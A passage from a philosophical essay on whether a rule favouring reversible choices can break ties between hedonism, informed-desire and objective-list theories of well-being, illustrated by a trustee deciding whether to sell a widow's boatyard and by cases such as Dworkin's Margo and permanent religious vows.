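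The economists' models use the third meaning. The planner who preserves the forest can still develop it later, so she has a second choice. The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston proposed a similar idea, which he called a "reversibility maxim". As Buhr and colleagues quote it, people should not disturb an ecosystem unless they can, "if we later wish, put it back as it was". Although the maxim is about restoring ecosystems, it protects people's ability to act on a later wish.

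A second choice can be more or less available. A company can resell its cars and computers, as Sunstein notes, but usually for much less than it paid. Availability also depends on who is choosing. Pols and Romijn discuss land in Tanzania that the government leased to foreign investors for 99 years. The country can expect to get the land back eventually, but the farmers who used it will not live that long. If the buyer of Ada's yard would sell it back for twice the price, a rich owner might be able to reverse the sale, but Ada might not. People with different theories of well-being can agree about all of this, because it concerns contracts, prices and lifespans.

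In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. Of the meanings used here, being able to choose again is mostly descriptive, while being able to compensate for a loss is evaluative, because it depends on what counts as making up for the loss. It is easy to switch between the two without noticing. Buhr and colleagues conclude that "irreversible", as environmental researchers use it, has become what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. When a trustee calls the sale of the yard irreversible, she may be reporting a term of the contract, or she may also mean that nothing could make up for losing the yard, and a hedonist can accept the first claim but reject the second.

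### What each theory lets a person recover

On Bentham's simple version of hedonism, Ada can't get back a pleasant year she misses, but enough extra pleasure later would fully make up for it, because only the year's pleasure matters. Losses are therefore easy to make up for, as long as the person lives long enough.

But the compensation has to be extra. Suppose Ada keeps the yard for a year, then sells it and enjoys the retirement she would have had anyway. Selling prevents further loss but doesn't make up for the first year. To make up for it, her second year in the two-year calculation would have to be twice as good as it would otherwise have been. A hedonist can therefore agree that Ada can choose again but deny that this would correct the mistake.

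Hedonists also have less reason than their rivals to treat particular objects as irreplaceable. Martin (1979) argues in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable* that utilitarianism can account for most persuasive appeals to irreplaceability, but cannot justify preserving an object that is irreplaceable because of its history. Utilitarianism is a theory of right action, but hedonism about well-being has the same limitation. For a hedonist, the boat that Ada began with her husband matters only because of the experiences it gives her. Another boat that moved her just as deeply would be just as good for her, and so would a replica she mistook for the original.

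For desire theorists, whether a choice is reversible depends on what the person wants. If Ada wants to see Venice and misses this year's trip, she can go next year and get what she wanted. But if she wants to launch the boat on her fortieth wedding anniversary, or make peace with a brother who is dying, a delay may frustrate the desire permanently. If she only wants the boat to be finished, she could sell the yard and let the buyer finish it, but that would not help if she wants to finish it herself. Even a contract that let her buy the yard back would not help if the buyer had already broken up the hull.

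Desire theorists also disagree about desires that fade. Suppose Ada sells the yard and a year later no longer cares about the boat. If only her present desires count, her loss is over, even though she has recovered nothing. If her past desires count too, the sale frustrated a desire she had held for years, and her later indifference does not undo that. So two desire theorists could agree on every fact about Ada's desires and still disagree about whether her loss was permanent.

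Objective-list theorists face a similar problem with goods that are available only at certain times of life. A gymnast can't put off her career until she is fifty, and a father can't put off his daughter's childhood. Other goods might still make up for missing these. Sunstein argues that people can see a friendship or a beach as qualitatively unique and still give it up for something they value more, because being distinctive doesn't make a good infinitely valuable. So whether an objective-list theorist thinks a long and happy retirement would make up for the boat might depend on how she weighs pleasure against achievement.

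The order of events may also matter. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman compares a life that steadily improves with one that steadily gets worse. Even if the good and bad moments add up to the same total, he expects most people to think the improving life is better. His explanation is that later events can change the significance of earlier ones. He imagines someone whose first ten years of marriage are unhappy. In one version, the marriage ends in divorce and she is soon happy with someone else. In the other, the couple learn from their troubles and become happy together. She is equally content afterwards either way, but the ten years that were wasted in the first version became the basis of her happiness in the second.

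If Velleman is right, a person can redeem some losses that a simple hedonist would call permanent. A miserable year at the yard might become a valuable part of Ada's life if she launches the boat at the end of it. But if she sells the yard with the boat half built, the year may have been wasted. The sale, which was supposed to correct the mistake of keeping the yard, would then have helped to make the year a loss.

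The theories disagree about compensation and about what would count as restoring what matters, so they can also disagree about whether the rule applies. A hedonist may think that future pleasure could compensate Ada for a mistake in either direction, in which case both options are reversible and the rule doesn't apply. An objective-list theorist who thinks that nothing could make up for the loss of the boat will say that only keeping the yard is reversible, so the rule applies.

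The trustee can avoid this disagreement by defining a choice as reversible when Ada could legally and practically choose again. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists could then sort options the same way. But this definition leaves out how much the closed option was worth. In *Irreversible Losses*, Spiekermann (2019) asks why people worry about losing the Great Barrier Reef and much less about filling in a local pond, when the loss of the pond might be just as irreversible. Spiekermann suggests, based on this comparison, that we need a substantial theory of what will be valuable to the people affected to explain which irreversible losses matter.

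A tiebreaker can partly avoid this problem. The trustee has already compared the two options under each theory, and if one were as trivial as the pond, they would probably not be tied. Spiekermann also regards uncertainty about values as a reason to avoid irreversible loss, since such loss removes options that may turn out to be more valuable. But the trustee must still decide whether next year's option is the same as this year's. If she treated every difference as important, no option would ever be available twice. If Ada sells next year, she will be a year older and have one year less of retirement ahead. A hedonist will think this difference important, but someone who cares only about who finishes the boat may not.

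She could stipulate that an option is still open if Ada can make the same legal transaction. That gives the rule neutrality of application, at least for the word "reversible", but makes it less attractive. People are drawn to reversible options because they hope to correct their mistakes, and on this definition the rule guarantees only that Ada could stop making the mistake. It is still in dispute whether she could recover what she had already lost by it.

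### Four test cases

Now that "reversible" means only that the chooser gets a second choice, we can ask which theories benefit from the rule. The table covers the boatyard and three other cases, one of which, the experience machine, has three versions. In each case, we assume that the chooser finds the theories evenly balanced. The "one-way" option leaves no second choice.

| Case | Hedonism favours | Informed-desire theory favours | Objective lists favour | One-way option | The rule sides with |
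|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boatyard, final sale | Selling | Keeping | Keeping, if achievement is listed | Selling | Informed desire and objective lists |
| Experience machine for life | Plugging in | Staying out | Staying out | Plugging in | Informed desire and objective lists |
| Machine with exits, standing offer | Plugging in | Staying out | Staying out | Neither | No theory |
| Machine with exits, offered only once | Plugging in | Staying out | Staying out | Staying out | Hedonism |
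| Contented person with dementia, earlier refusal of treatment | Treating | Withholding treatment | Depends on the list | Withholding treatment | Hedonism |
| Permanent religious vows | Leaving | Taking the vows | Depends on the list | Taking the vows | Hedonism |

In Nozick's description of the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a person chooses her experiences for about two years at a time, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years' worth. She could presumably decide during a break not to go back in. If the offer also stays open indefinitely, she can reverse either choice, and the tiebreaker does not apply. But if she will never have another chance to use the machine, staying out is the irreversible choice, and the tiebreaker favours plugging in. Retellings often make plugging in permanent, so that it becomes the irreversible choice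 and the tiebreaker favours staying out.

The value of real achievement is the same in these versions. A desire theorist who thinks life in the machine is bad for someone who wants to write a real novel will think so whether she spends two years inside or fifty, although fifty would be a greater loss. The rule's advice differs because the exits and the terms of the offer differ.

The dementia case comes from Ronald Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993). Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a visiting medical student thought one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin then imagines that, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He distinguishes between her experiential interests, such as pleasure and comfort, and her critical interests, which concern what makes her life as a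 whole a good one. He argues that doctors should follow the document even though Margo is content, because she still has critical interests after losing the ability to think about them.

Rebecca Dresser rejected this conclusion in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argues that many people do not live by the kind of overall plan Dworkin describes, and that people who sign such documents may know very little about what dementia would be like for them. She thinks doctors should give priority to Margo as she is now, who would otherwise lose a life she enjoys for the sake of values she no longer holds.

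Dworkin's critical interests are not simply informed desires, since he thinks people can be wrong about what makes their lives good. But an informed-desire theory that counts a person's settled past wishes would support the document for similar reasons. One that counts only present wishes would probably agree with the hedonist that the doctors should treat her. Dresser's point about knowledge also applies to informed-desire theories, because if Margo did not understand what dementia would be like, her refusal may not have been an informed desire. The theories disagree in the way the table shows only if Margo was well informed when she signed and her past wishes still count.

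Suppose Margo now has pneumonia. If her doctors treat it, they can still follow the document the next time she falls ill, but if they don't and she dies, no one can choose again. The rule therefore favours treatment, against what Margo wanted when she was well and fully informed. A defender of Dworkin could reply that every additional year makes her life end in the way she hoped to avoid, and that no later decision will remove those years. The neutral definition does not count this objection, because it is about restoration.

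End-of-life cases do not always go this way. A patient might face pain for most of her remaining months but want to live until her daughter's wedding. Hedonism may favour ending treatment, while an informed-desire theory favours continuing it. Ending treatment is still the irreversible option, so this time the rule gives the same answer as the informed-desire theory.

In the last case, Agnes wants to take permanent vows in a Catholic religious order. Church law normally requires at least three years of temporary vows first, and Agnes has completed six. She expects life in the order to be less pleasant than life outside, but she wants to commit herself to it anyway. Her other choice is to leave, and the order would take her back if she changed her mind. The Church releases people from permanent vows only for very serious reasons, so taking them is nearly irreversible. An adviser who found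 the theories evenly balanced and followed the rule would tell her to leave.

This is awkward for the view that the tiebreaker is really informed-desire theory. By stipulation, Agnes is fully informed and thinking clearly, so on an informed-desire theory there is no better-informed choice to wait for. More time could help only by changing the adviser's mind about which theory is true. The rule still blocks what she wants because it is irreversible.

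The rule can also lead to the same advice year after year if the adviser still finds the theories evenly balanced. Agnes could spend decades outside the order, able to return but with the same reason not to. Ada's trustee could likewise keep the yard every year until Ada was too old to enjoy retirement. Each decision would leave the other option open, but after enough of them that option might no longer be worth taking. If nothing in those years helps the chooser decide between the theories, the chooser will never act on the one that favours the one-way step.

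### Does one theory favour one-way steps more often?

When the rule applies in these cases, it works against whichever theory favours the irreversible step. In two of the four basic cases, that is the informed-desire theory. This pattern does not show that the rule is neutral in its effects, because a rule can consistently favour one side without naming it. If a parent gave every disputed toy to the taller child, for example, the same child would get the toy each time.

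In ties between hedonism and an informed-desire theory where exactly one option is one-way, let *h* be the proportion in which hedonism favours the one-way option. The rule then favours informed desire in a proportion *h* of these ties and hedonism in the rest. If every case counts equally, the rule is neutral in effect between the two theories only if *h* is one half. If *h* were 0.7, the rule would favour informed desire in seven cases out of ten. Objective-list theories complicate the count because they sometimes agree with hedonism and sometimes with informed desire, but they too will lose more often if they more often favour the one-way option.

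There is some reason to expect *h* to be high, because ending something is usually easier than starting it again. Ada could sell in an afternoon a business that took her family decades to build, and a career or an old friendship can also be ended much faster than it was built. People's considered desires often concern such projects and relationships, and the achievements on objective lists often involve them too. When a project becomes a burden, hedonism may favour giving it up while the other theories favour continuing. Since continuing usually leaves the person free to stop later, the rule would favour keeping existing commitments and so tend to count against hedonism.

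But a hedonist has no reason to want an irreversible step for its own sake. If Ada could lease the yard for a year, that might give her the same easy days as selling it, and a hedonist would be just as satisfied. The experience machine would be just as pleasant if people could leave it. Careful advisers can often find a reversible version of what hedonism recommends, and the rule doesn't count against that version if the rival option is also reversible.

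Some informed desires cannot be satisfied in this way. Agnes wants to bind herself for life, so a series of one-year promises would not give her what she wants, whether or not being bound is good in itself. Someone who wants to adopt a child does not want a trial period that she can extend or cancel. If advisers always looked for reversible versions, the count would lose many of the one-way steps that hedonism favours but keep more of those that informed desire favours. This would lower *h*, perhaps below one half.

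Objective list theories can favour reversible or irreversible choices, depending on what is on the list. A list that includes friendship, knowledge and health will often favour preserving what a person already has, which tends to leave her able to choose again later. But a list that includes parenthood will sometimes favour having a child, and a list that includes great achievement may favour giving up a secure career for an opportunity that comes only once. In the career case, both choices may be irreversible, since the person may be unable to return to the career if she leaves and will never have the opportunity again if she stays. The rule would then favour neither choice.

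Estimating *h* would require a survey of real decisions. Researchers could sample the records of trustees or hospital ethics committees, work out what each theory recommended in each case, and pick out the near-ties. They would then note which options left a second choice and tally the results. Cases from philosophy books would be a poor substitute because philosophers often make their examples permanent to sharpen the disagreement, as in retellings of the experience machine, and so exaggerate how common irreversible choices are.

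The survey would be hard to carry out without taking sides. Records of people's moods might show roughly what hedonism recommends. Researchers can't directly observe what someone would want with full information, so they would have to rely on something like the wishes of people who had tried both kinds of life. Objective-list theorists would first have to agree on a list.

The answer would also depend on how confident the person using the rule was in each theory. Someone with equal confidence in hedonism and an informed-desire theory has a tie when the choice matters equally on both theories. Someone with 20% confidence in hedonism and 80% in the desire theory has a tie only when the choice matters four times as much on hedonism. The second person's ties would therefore include more cases of severe pain or great pleasure. If hedonism is more likely to favour an irreversible option in such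 cases, as it may for the patient who wants to see the wedding, *h* would be higher for her. The rule would then favour the informed-desire theory more often than it would for the first person.

Counting cases also leaves out how much is at stake in each. Suppose a trustee has equal confidence in the two theories, and the rule sides with informed desire in seven small decisions and with hedonism in three large ones. If each small decision is worth 1 and each large one is worth 10, hedonism loses 7 and the desire theory loses 30. The rule then looks biased towards informed desire if we count cases, but towards hedonism if we add up the stakes. Permanent vows and refusals of treatment are rarer than decisions about property, but they may matter far more to the people who make them.

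The rule could therefore have different effects in different institutions. A trustee who uses it to manage family businesses might mostly protect projects like Ada's against the appeal of an easier life, while a doctor who uses it on a dementia ward might mostly override wishes that patients expressed when they were well.

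## Who decides later that a mistake was made, and by what standard?

Waiting came out ahead in the two-year calculation on the assumption that there would be a useful correction signal, more likely to favour selling the boatyard if hedonism is true than if the desire theory is true. The obvious signal to use is Ada's own opinion at the end of the year. But her opinion has an authority under an informed-desire theory that it lacks under hedonism or an objective-list theory, so a trustee who relies on it may be favouring that theory without noticing.

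### What a year at the yard can show

If the trustee kept the yard and took careful notes on Ada's work, moods and wishes, the trustee might correct a factual error. But the notes would be the same whichever theory of well-being were true. Hedonism, for example, is a theory about what Ada's tiredness means for her well-being, not about how tired she will be.

This affects the formula, in which *q* is the chance of a "sell" signal if hedonism is true and *f* is the chance if the desire theory is true. Suppose the trustee will sell if Ada has ten bad weeks, and the chance of that is 40% on either theory. Then *q* and *f* are both 0.4, and the option value is zero. If the trustee waited for twenty bad weeks instead, both numbers would fall by the same amount. The earlier comparison with a doctor undecided between two diagnoses fails here, because a medical test can help when different diseases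 affect the body differently, whereas the truth of hedonism would have no effect on Ada's year.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if the trustee might learn the size of a benefit, which the two-year calculation treated as known. Suppose that, if hedonism is true, a year of retirement is better than a year at the yard by either 8 or 2, with equal probability. The average is still 5, so the theories are still evenly balanced. If the trustee finds out after a year that the figure is 8, selling is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 for the second year and keeping is worth 2.5, so she sells. If the figure is 2, selling is worth only 1, so she keeps the yard. The second year is then worth 3.25 on average instead of 2.5, so waiting has an option value of 0.75.

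A hedonist and a desire theorist can both accept this argument, because the trustee's confidence in each theory stays the same and she learns only how much is at stake according to one of them. But she has done nothing about theoretical error. If hedonism is true and the year is only mildly unpleasant, she will keep the yard and go on making the mistake. The calculation also ignores how little the year would teach her about retirement.

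### Ada's verdict as the standard

A trustee who wanted to learn more would probably ask Ada. Suppose Ada has been tired and low for most of the year, but thinks it over calmly and says she is glad they kept the yard. A desire theorist will conclude that keeping it was right, but a hedonist will conclude only that Ada cares enough about the boat to be unhappy for it, which everyone already knew. A trustee who takes Ada's answer to show that there was no mistake is judging the year by an informed-desire theory.

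By that theory's standard, a well-informed verdict cannot be a false alarm. By the standard of hedonism or an objective list, it can.

The problem remains if selling is the reversible option. Suppose the trustee sells the yard with a right to buy it back, and Ada has the most pleasant year of her life but still wants to finish the boat. A trustee who follows Ada's verdict will buy the yard back and call the sale a mistake. The argument for waiting worked the same way when the two theories swapped places, but Ada's verdict follows her desires, and therefore the same theory, in both versions.

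The trustee's choice of question also matters. Many social scientists ask people how satisfied they are with their lives as a whole. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that equating well-being with life satisfaction amounts to accepting a desire theory that counts only people's desires about their lives overall. It maintains that individuals decide what makes their lives go well only on this kind of view, and not on hedonism or other desire theories. So a trustee who used Ada's overall satisfaction as the correction signal would be taking a position that even many desire theorists reject.

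The central objection to the tiebreaker is that the facts about Ada's year, which everyone can accept, can't show that the trustee relied on the wrong theory. Ada's verdict can seem to show this, but only to someone who already accepts a theory on which her verdict settles the matter.

### Can one person judge all her possible lives?

Even an informed-desire theorist could not simply take Ada's word at the end of the year. On this theory, her good depends on what she would want if she understood both the yard and retirement, and by then she would know a lot about the yard but very little about retirement.

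Full-information accounts are informed-desire theories that base a person's good on what she would want if she knew everything relevant. In Peter Railton's influential 1986 version, what is good for someone is what his fully informed self would want his actual self to want. Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If Lonnie understood his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids.

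Loeb (1995) traces the lasting appeal of these accounts to two intuitions. Roughly, what is good for a person should be able to motivate her, and she is better placed to recognise it when she knows more. Loeb doubts that a single theory can accommodate both.

Lonnie's informed self only has to know some medicine. Ada's would have to know what it is like to live each of the lives open to her, and *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that this makes the approach unworkable. A description of a life may leave out things that a person can learn only by living it. If Ada's informed self lived the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones would prevent her from finding out what the yard is like for a woman who has known nothing else. She might instead forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end. But *Against utilitarianism*,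 an outline of the debate by the writer Gwern, points out that the judgements she formed along the way could then conflict, and someone would have to explain how to weigh them.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that the limitations a full-information account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". He compares it with Michael Sandel's complaint that people in Rawls's original position, stripped of their particular circumstances, are too abstract to choose anything. On this view, a better-informed Ada might not be a better judge, because she might have lost whatever made her care about the boat.

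Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls the ideal of full information a "birds-eye point of view" that would include every point of view a person would have in the different lives she could lead. Norlin (1995), in a review of the paper, distinguishes two of Rosati's arguments against this ideal. The first is that a person may not care what her ideal adviser wants for her. For example, the adviser needs empathy to understand how a woman's bluntness hurts her friends, but if the woman has no empathy herself, the adviser's recommendations may not move her. The second is that there may be no such adviser. Unlike a choice between licorice and peach ice cream, a choice between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness changes a person's tastes. Anyone who could fully appreciate both lives might be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference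 between them.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply to theories that require a person to know everything about her options, not to those that require her to know only what she can. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) defends a modest theory of this sort, on which a person's preferences can count even if she is not completely informed or perfectly consistent. How much she needs to know may depend on the choice she faces.

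The modest theory is more plausible and makes the tiebreaker easier to apply, because Ada might know enough after a year at the yard. But she might also know enough after a year of retirement, and her preferences in the two cases could differ. A full-information account was meant to settle such disagreements by appealing to someone who understood both lives. A modest theory needs another way to decide which preference counts.

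If a fully informed Ada knew which theory of well-being was true, her verdict could expose theoretical errors. But Fumagalli quotes Alexander Sarch's objection that a full-information theory becomes "unilluminating" if the information includes the true theory of welfare. If she knew that hedonism was true, for example, she would want whatever was most pleasant, but it would be good for her because it was pleasant, so her informed desire would no longer explain why it was good.

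### When the choice changes the judge

Ada may also change during the year. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has what Elster calls an adaptive preference, because he has stopped wanting the grapes only because he can't have them, and he doesn't notice that this is the reason. Ada might similarly stop wanting an easier life because she no longer expects one. If the trustee then took Ada's contentment to show that keeping the yard was right, the trustee would be using an effect of the choice to justify it. The effect may be weaker while the other option is still available, since experiments suggest that people reconcile themselves less readily to decisions they can undo. Elster also describes the opposite pattern, in which people want things because they can't have them.

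Contentment can mislead even without self-deception. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it". In one of her examples, parents are deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. They may know that they will be glad if they decline, because they will love the person their child has become and won't wish for a different one. Harman argues that their gladness could be reasonable and still not show that declining was the better choice. In the same way, Ada might take on an apprentice at the yard and become so fond of him that she can't wish she had sold. She would have good reason to be glad she met him, but retirement might still have been better for her.

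The opposite verdict is just as hard to interpret. Hermerén, Brinck and colleagues, in *Value uncertainty and value instability in decision-making*, distinguish a person who doesn't yet know enough to tell what she values from one whose values change. Suppose Ada says at the end of the year that she doesn't care about the boat. If she has discovered that she never did, keeping the yard was probably a mistake on an informed-desire theory. If she cared about it until the spring and then stopped, keeping the yard may have been right at the time. Ada may not know which happened.

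In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) considers people who can predict how their choice will change their preferences. One must choose between teaching philosophy in Oxford and becoming a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Another will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single.

Ada's later preferences can't provide a useful correction signal if they depend only on whether she has the yard. If she will come to prefer whatever she has, a year at the yard will never produce a signal to sell, so *q* and *f* are both 0. If she will come to prefer whatever she doesn't have, the year will always produce that signal, so both are 1. The option value is zero in either case. In the second case, the trustee would sell the yard and think she had corrected a mistake, but a year later Ada would want it back.

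Bykvist doubts that more information would solve this problem. Suppose a man wants to be married but learns that he won't want this once he is. He may stop wanting it now, but only if his desire depends on his continuing to have it. Desires that come from a person's ideals do not depend on whether they will last. Someone who wants to be honest in ten years wants this even supposing that he will have become dishonest by then and stopped caring. Ada's desire to finish her husband's boat may likewise not depend on whether she will still care about it next year.

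His own solution is to count a person's attitude to a life only in the situation where she is living it. The numbers below come from one of his cases, with Ada's options added. A positive number means she favours a life, a negative number means she is against it, and zero means she is neutral.

| | Her attitude to life at the yard | Her attitude to retirement |
|---|---|---|
| If she keeps the yard | 0 | −2 |
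| If she sells | 8 | 6 |

Ada will prefer the yard whether she keeps it or sells it. But if she keeps it, she will be indifferent to her life, and if she sells, she will like her life a good deal, though she will like the thought of the yard even more. Bykvist compares how much she would like each life, 0 against 6, and concludes that she is better off retired. The 6 already takes into account any regret that would make her retirement worse. A trustee who used regret as the correction signal would wrongly treat the sale as the mistake, because Ada would regret selling the yard and would not regret keeping it.

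So even desire theorists can disagree about whether Ada's preference for the other option shows that a choice was wrong. If Bykvist is right, the trustee needs to know how Ada would feel about each life while living it, but a year at the yard could provide that information for only one of them.

Parenthood makes both difficulties worse. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know what having a child will be like for them until they have one, and that the experience may change what they care about most. A woman deciding whether to have her first child therefore cannot work out in advance whether she will later think she made a mistake, and her values may have changed by the time she judges.

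Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, describes Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. She will be happy with her decision either way and will strongly prefer whichever life she ends up with. Baumann doubts that it makes sense to compare how happy she would be in each life, or how much she would get of what she wants. How satisfied her preferences are depends on the range of options she has in view, and how happy she is depends on the limits of her experience and on her standards, all of which may differ between the two lives. He concludes that there may be no better option. On his view, hedonists have this problem as well as those who measure well-being by satisfied desires.

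In a footnote, Baumann mentions something close to the tiebreaker. When a major decision is tied, a person might put it off in the hope that the tie will turn out to be only apparent, since waiting may do little harm compared with choosing wrongly. This hope is reasonable if time will bring relevant evidence. But Simone can try out only childlessness, because she cannot stop being a parent after a year. Whatever she learns while she waits, she will learn as a childless woman. Baumann notes that a childless life often strengthens attitudes that fit badly with having children, so waiting is itself likely to make her a little less inclined to have a child.

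This bias favours whichever option the rule has already selected, because the person who later judges that option will have been living with it. If Ada keeps the yard, she will be used to boatbuilding by the time she decides whether she should have retired, whereas if she sells it with a right to buy it back, she will be used to retirement. The bias therefore need not favour an informed-desire theory over its rivals.

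### Learning from mistaken predictions

People learn less about their own feelings from experiences like Ada's year at the yard than one might expect. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reviews research on how people predict their feelings. People are usually right about whether an event will feel good or bad, but often overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. In one study, kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points on a 100-point scale. A year after the operation, they reported a rise of only 15 points. They also remembered their quality of life before the transplant as much lower than they had reported at the time, so comparing the present with their memories would have exaggerated the benefit.

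Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, suspected that people keep making such errors, despite many chances to notice them, because they misremember their predictions. Before the 2008 US presidential election, they asked voters how happy they would be a week after each possible result, on a scale from 1 to 9. The 73 supporters of John McCain, who lost, predicted an average of 1.89 if Barack Obama won. A week after the election, they rated their happiness at 2.73 on average and remembered having predicted 2.44. They had been too pessimistic, but misremembering their predictions hid most of the error.

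In another study, the researchers changed people's moods with music. A week after Hillary Clinton conceded the Democratic nomination, they asked 52 students how happy they had expected Obama's nomination to make them. Students listening to sombre music by Mahler remembered expecting less happiness than students listening to cheerful music by Mozart, with averages of 5.54 and 6.75 on a nine-point scale.

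Two further studies linked these memory lapses to a failure to learn. Forty students predicted how happy they would be at the end of the semester with and without an important purchase. They expected it to make a large difference, but those who bought the item ended up no happier than those who didn't. Students who remembered their predictions fairly accurately then lowered their general estimate of how much purchases affect happiness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. Those who badly misremembered their predictions lowered it by only 0.27.

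In the last study, students greatly overestimated how much their enjoyment of one jellybean flavour would depend on the flavour they ate before it. After the tasting, the researchers showed some students their original predictions, then asked all of them to make a similar prediction about ice cream. Those who had seen their earlier predictions reduced the expected effect by 31.8 points, compared with 11.9 for the rest.

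The studies were small, and an election or a jellybean is very different from a year of hard work. The connection between memory and learning in the purchase study also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Meyvis and colleagues found the same lapse of memory in several quite different settings. If Ada expected to love the year and found it dull, she might come to believe that she had always expected it to be dull. She would then see no mistake to learn from, and might make the same prediction about the following year. The jellybean study suggests writing down Ada's expectations before the year begins and showing them to her at the end. A hedonist could recommend this easy precaution as readily as a desire theorist could, although it would help only with factual errors.

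### A verdict as evidence

Hedonists and objective-list theorists can treat Ada's verdict as evidence of what is good for her without believing that it makes anything good for her. Fumagalli describes a view of this kind, which Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson defended in 2009. On their view, people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them if they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what would benefit them. An economist can then use preferences to measure well-being without accepting a desire theory.

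John Stuart Mill, a hedonist, also gave preferences this role. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he wrote that if all or almost all of those who have experienced two pleasures prefer one of them, it is the more desirable pleasure. He called such people "the only competent judges". Critics have long doubted whether this is consistent with his hedonism, because people might prefer the less pleasant of two experiences for reasons other than pleasure. But a hedonist can avoid that objection by treating the judges' preference as fallible evidence of which experience is more pleasant.

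The philosopher David Enoch uses a watch to illustrate the difference between evidence and a standard, in a passage quoted in a comment on *Against utilitarianism*. A watch gives the right time only when it is working, so its owner has a reason to check the battery. If the watch's reading determined what time it was, there would be nothing to check. Hedonists and objective-list theorists can treat Ada's verdict like the reading on an ordinary watch, as evidence that could be wrong. Enoch uses the comparison to challenge informed-desire theorists, who think that desires make things good for people but still insist on improving those desires first.

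This reply shows that consulting Ada is not in itself a bias towards informed desire. But the theories will still disagree about when to overrule her. Suppose Ada says she is glad they kept the yard, but the trustee's notes show that she was miserable for most of the year. A hedonist will conclude that her verdict is wrong. A desire theorist will ask whether she has forgotten how miserable she was, and will accept her verdict if she hasn't. So the theories can disagree in just the sort of case for which the trustee wanted a tiebreaker.

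Ada's verdict may also not meet the conditions for good evidence. She wants to finish the boat partly for her late husband's sake, so she may not be trying to benefit herself at all. She also wouldn't qualify as one of Mill's judges, because she has never been retired. The trustee could ask people who ran a business like Ada's and then retired, and if nearly all of them preferred retirement, a hedonist would have better evidence than Ada could give. But those people are available now, so this is a reason to ask them rather than to keep the yard for a year.

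Even with a perfectly reliable watch of this kind, the trustee could correct only factual errors, because it would not show whether pleasure or desire determined what was good for Ada.

### Other signals

The trustee could use a correction signal other than Ada's verdict, but each likely candidate is a poor guide on at least one theory of well-being.

| Correction signal | What it can reveal | The theory it serves worst |
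|---|---|---|
| Ada's considered verdict | What she wants after a year at the yard | Hedonism in Ada's case, and objective lists where someone has learned to do without a listed good |
| Her mood, recorded through the year | How pleasant the year was | Informed desire, if she wants something other than pleasant experience |
| An outsider's assessment against a list | How much achievement, friendship and so on the year contained | Informed desire, if she wants something that is not on the list |
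| Philosophical argument | Whether to be more confident in one of the theories | Hedonism, if the arguments rest on intuitions that hedonists distrust |

A hedonist would prefer to judge the choice by Ada's mood. The Happier Lives Institute recommends asking people repeatedly how they feel at the time, because they are bad at summarising their feelings afterwards. Just after a colonoscopy, for example, patients judged the total pain by its worst moment and the last few minutes, and didn't remember longer procedures as more painful. If Ada answered a short question about her mood every day, the trustee would have a much better record of the year's pleasures than Ada's memory. But if the trustee sold the yard because the record showed low moods, she would be judging the choice by hedonism. A desire theorist could accept the record as accurate and point out that a good mood was never Ada's reason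 for wanting to finish the boat.

The mood record is less of a problem for an objective-list theorist, because most lists include pleasure, which the record measures. An outsider's assessment would cover the other goods. It would also deal better with adaptive preferences, because an assessor could notice that Ada had lost her friends even if she had stopped missing them. However, the trustee would first have to decide what belonged on the list. A desire theorist would object that nobody had asked Ada. She might have spent the year on something that she wanted with full information but that the assessor didn't count as a good.

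Only philosophical argument addresses theoretical error. It could make *q* greater than *f*, because a careful person is presumably a little more likely to find hedonism convincing if it is true than if it is false. The trustee would read and reflect during the year, and sell if she became more confident in hedonism. She wouldn't need to assume any theory in advance, and the case for waiting would again be the same whichever option was reversible.

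But the effect would probably be very small. Philosophers have argued about hedonism since antiquity without settling the matter, so one more year is unlikely to make much difference. If *q* were 0.52 and *f* were 0.48, the option value would be 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.1, compared with 10 for the right choice over the two years. That would break an exact tie, but if the theories were balanced only in the looser sense, the trustee would have no reason to think that such a small gain outweighed anything she had failed to measure.

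She also has no way to check whether philosophical reflection is reliable, because nobody has an independent record of which theory of well-being was right in past cases. A hedonist may suspect that reflection is unreliable. Many arguments against hedonism rely on intuitions about cases such as the experience machine, and hedonists have their own explanation of why the machine repels people. If that explanation is correct, people would have equally strong intuitions even in a world where hedonism was true. A trustee who relied on those intuitions would be unlikely to sell whichever theory was true, and *q* and *f* would both be low and almost equal.

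## Does keeping a choice open itself make a life better or worse?

In the two-year calculation, a year at the boatyard was worth the same to Ada whether or not she might have to leave at the end of it. Some experiments suggest this assumption is wrong, because people seem to grow fonder of what they have chosen when they can no longer exchange it. Keeping a choice open may therefore make people less fond of what they chose. Hedonists would have to count that as a loss, but some desire theorists might count the same openness as a benefit.

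### Prints and posters

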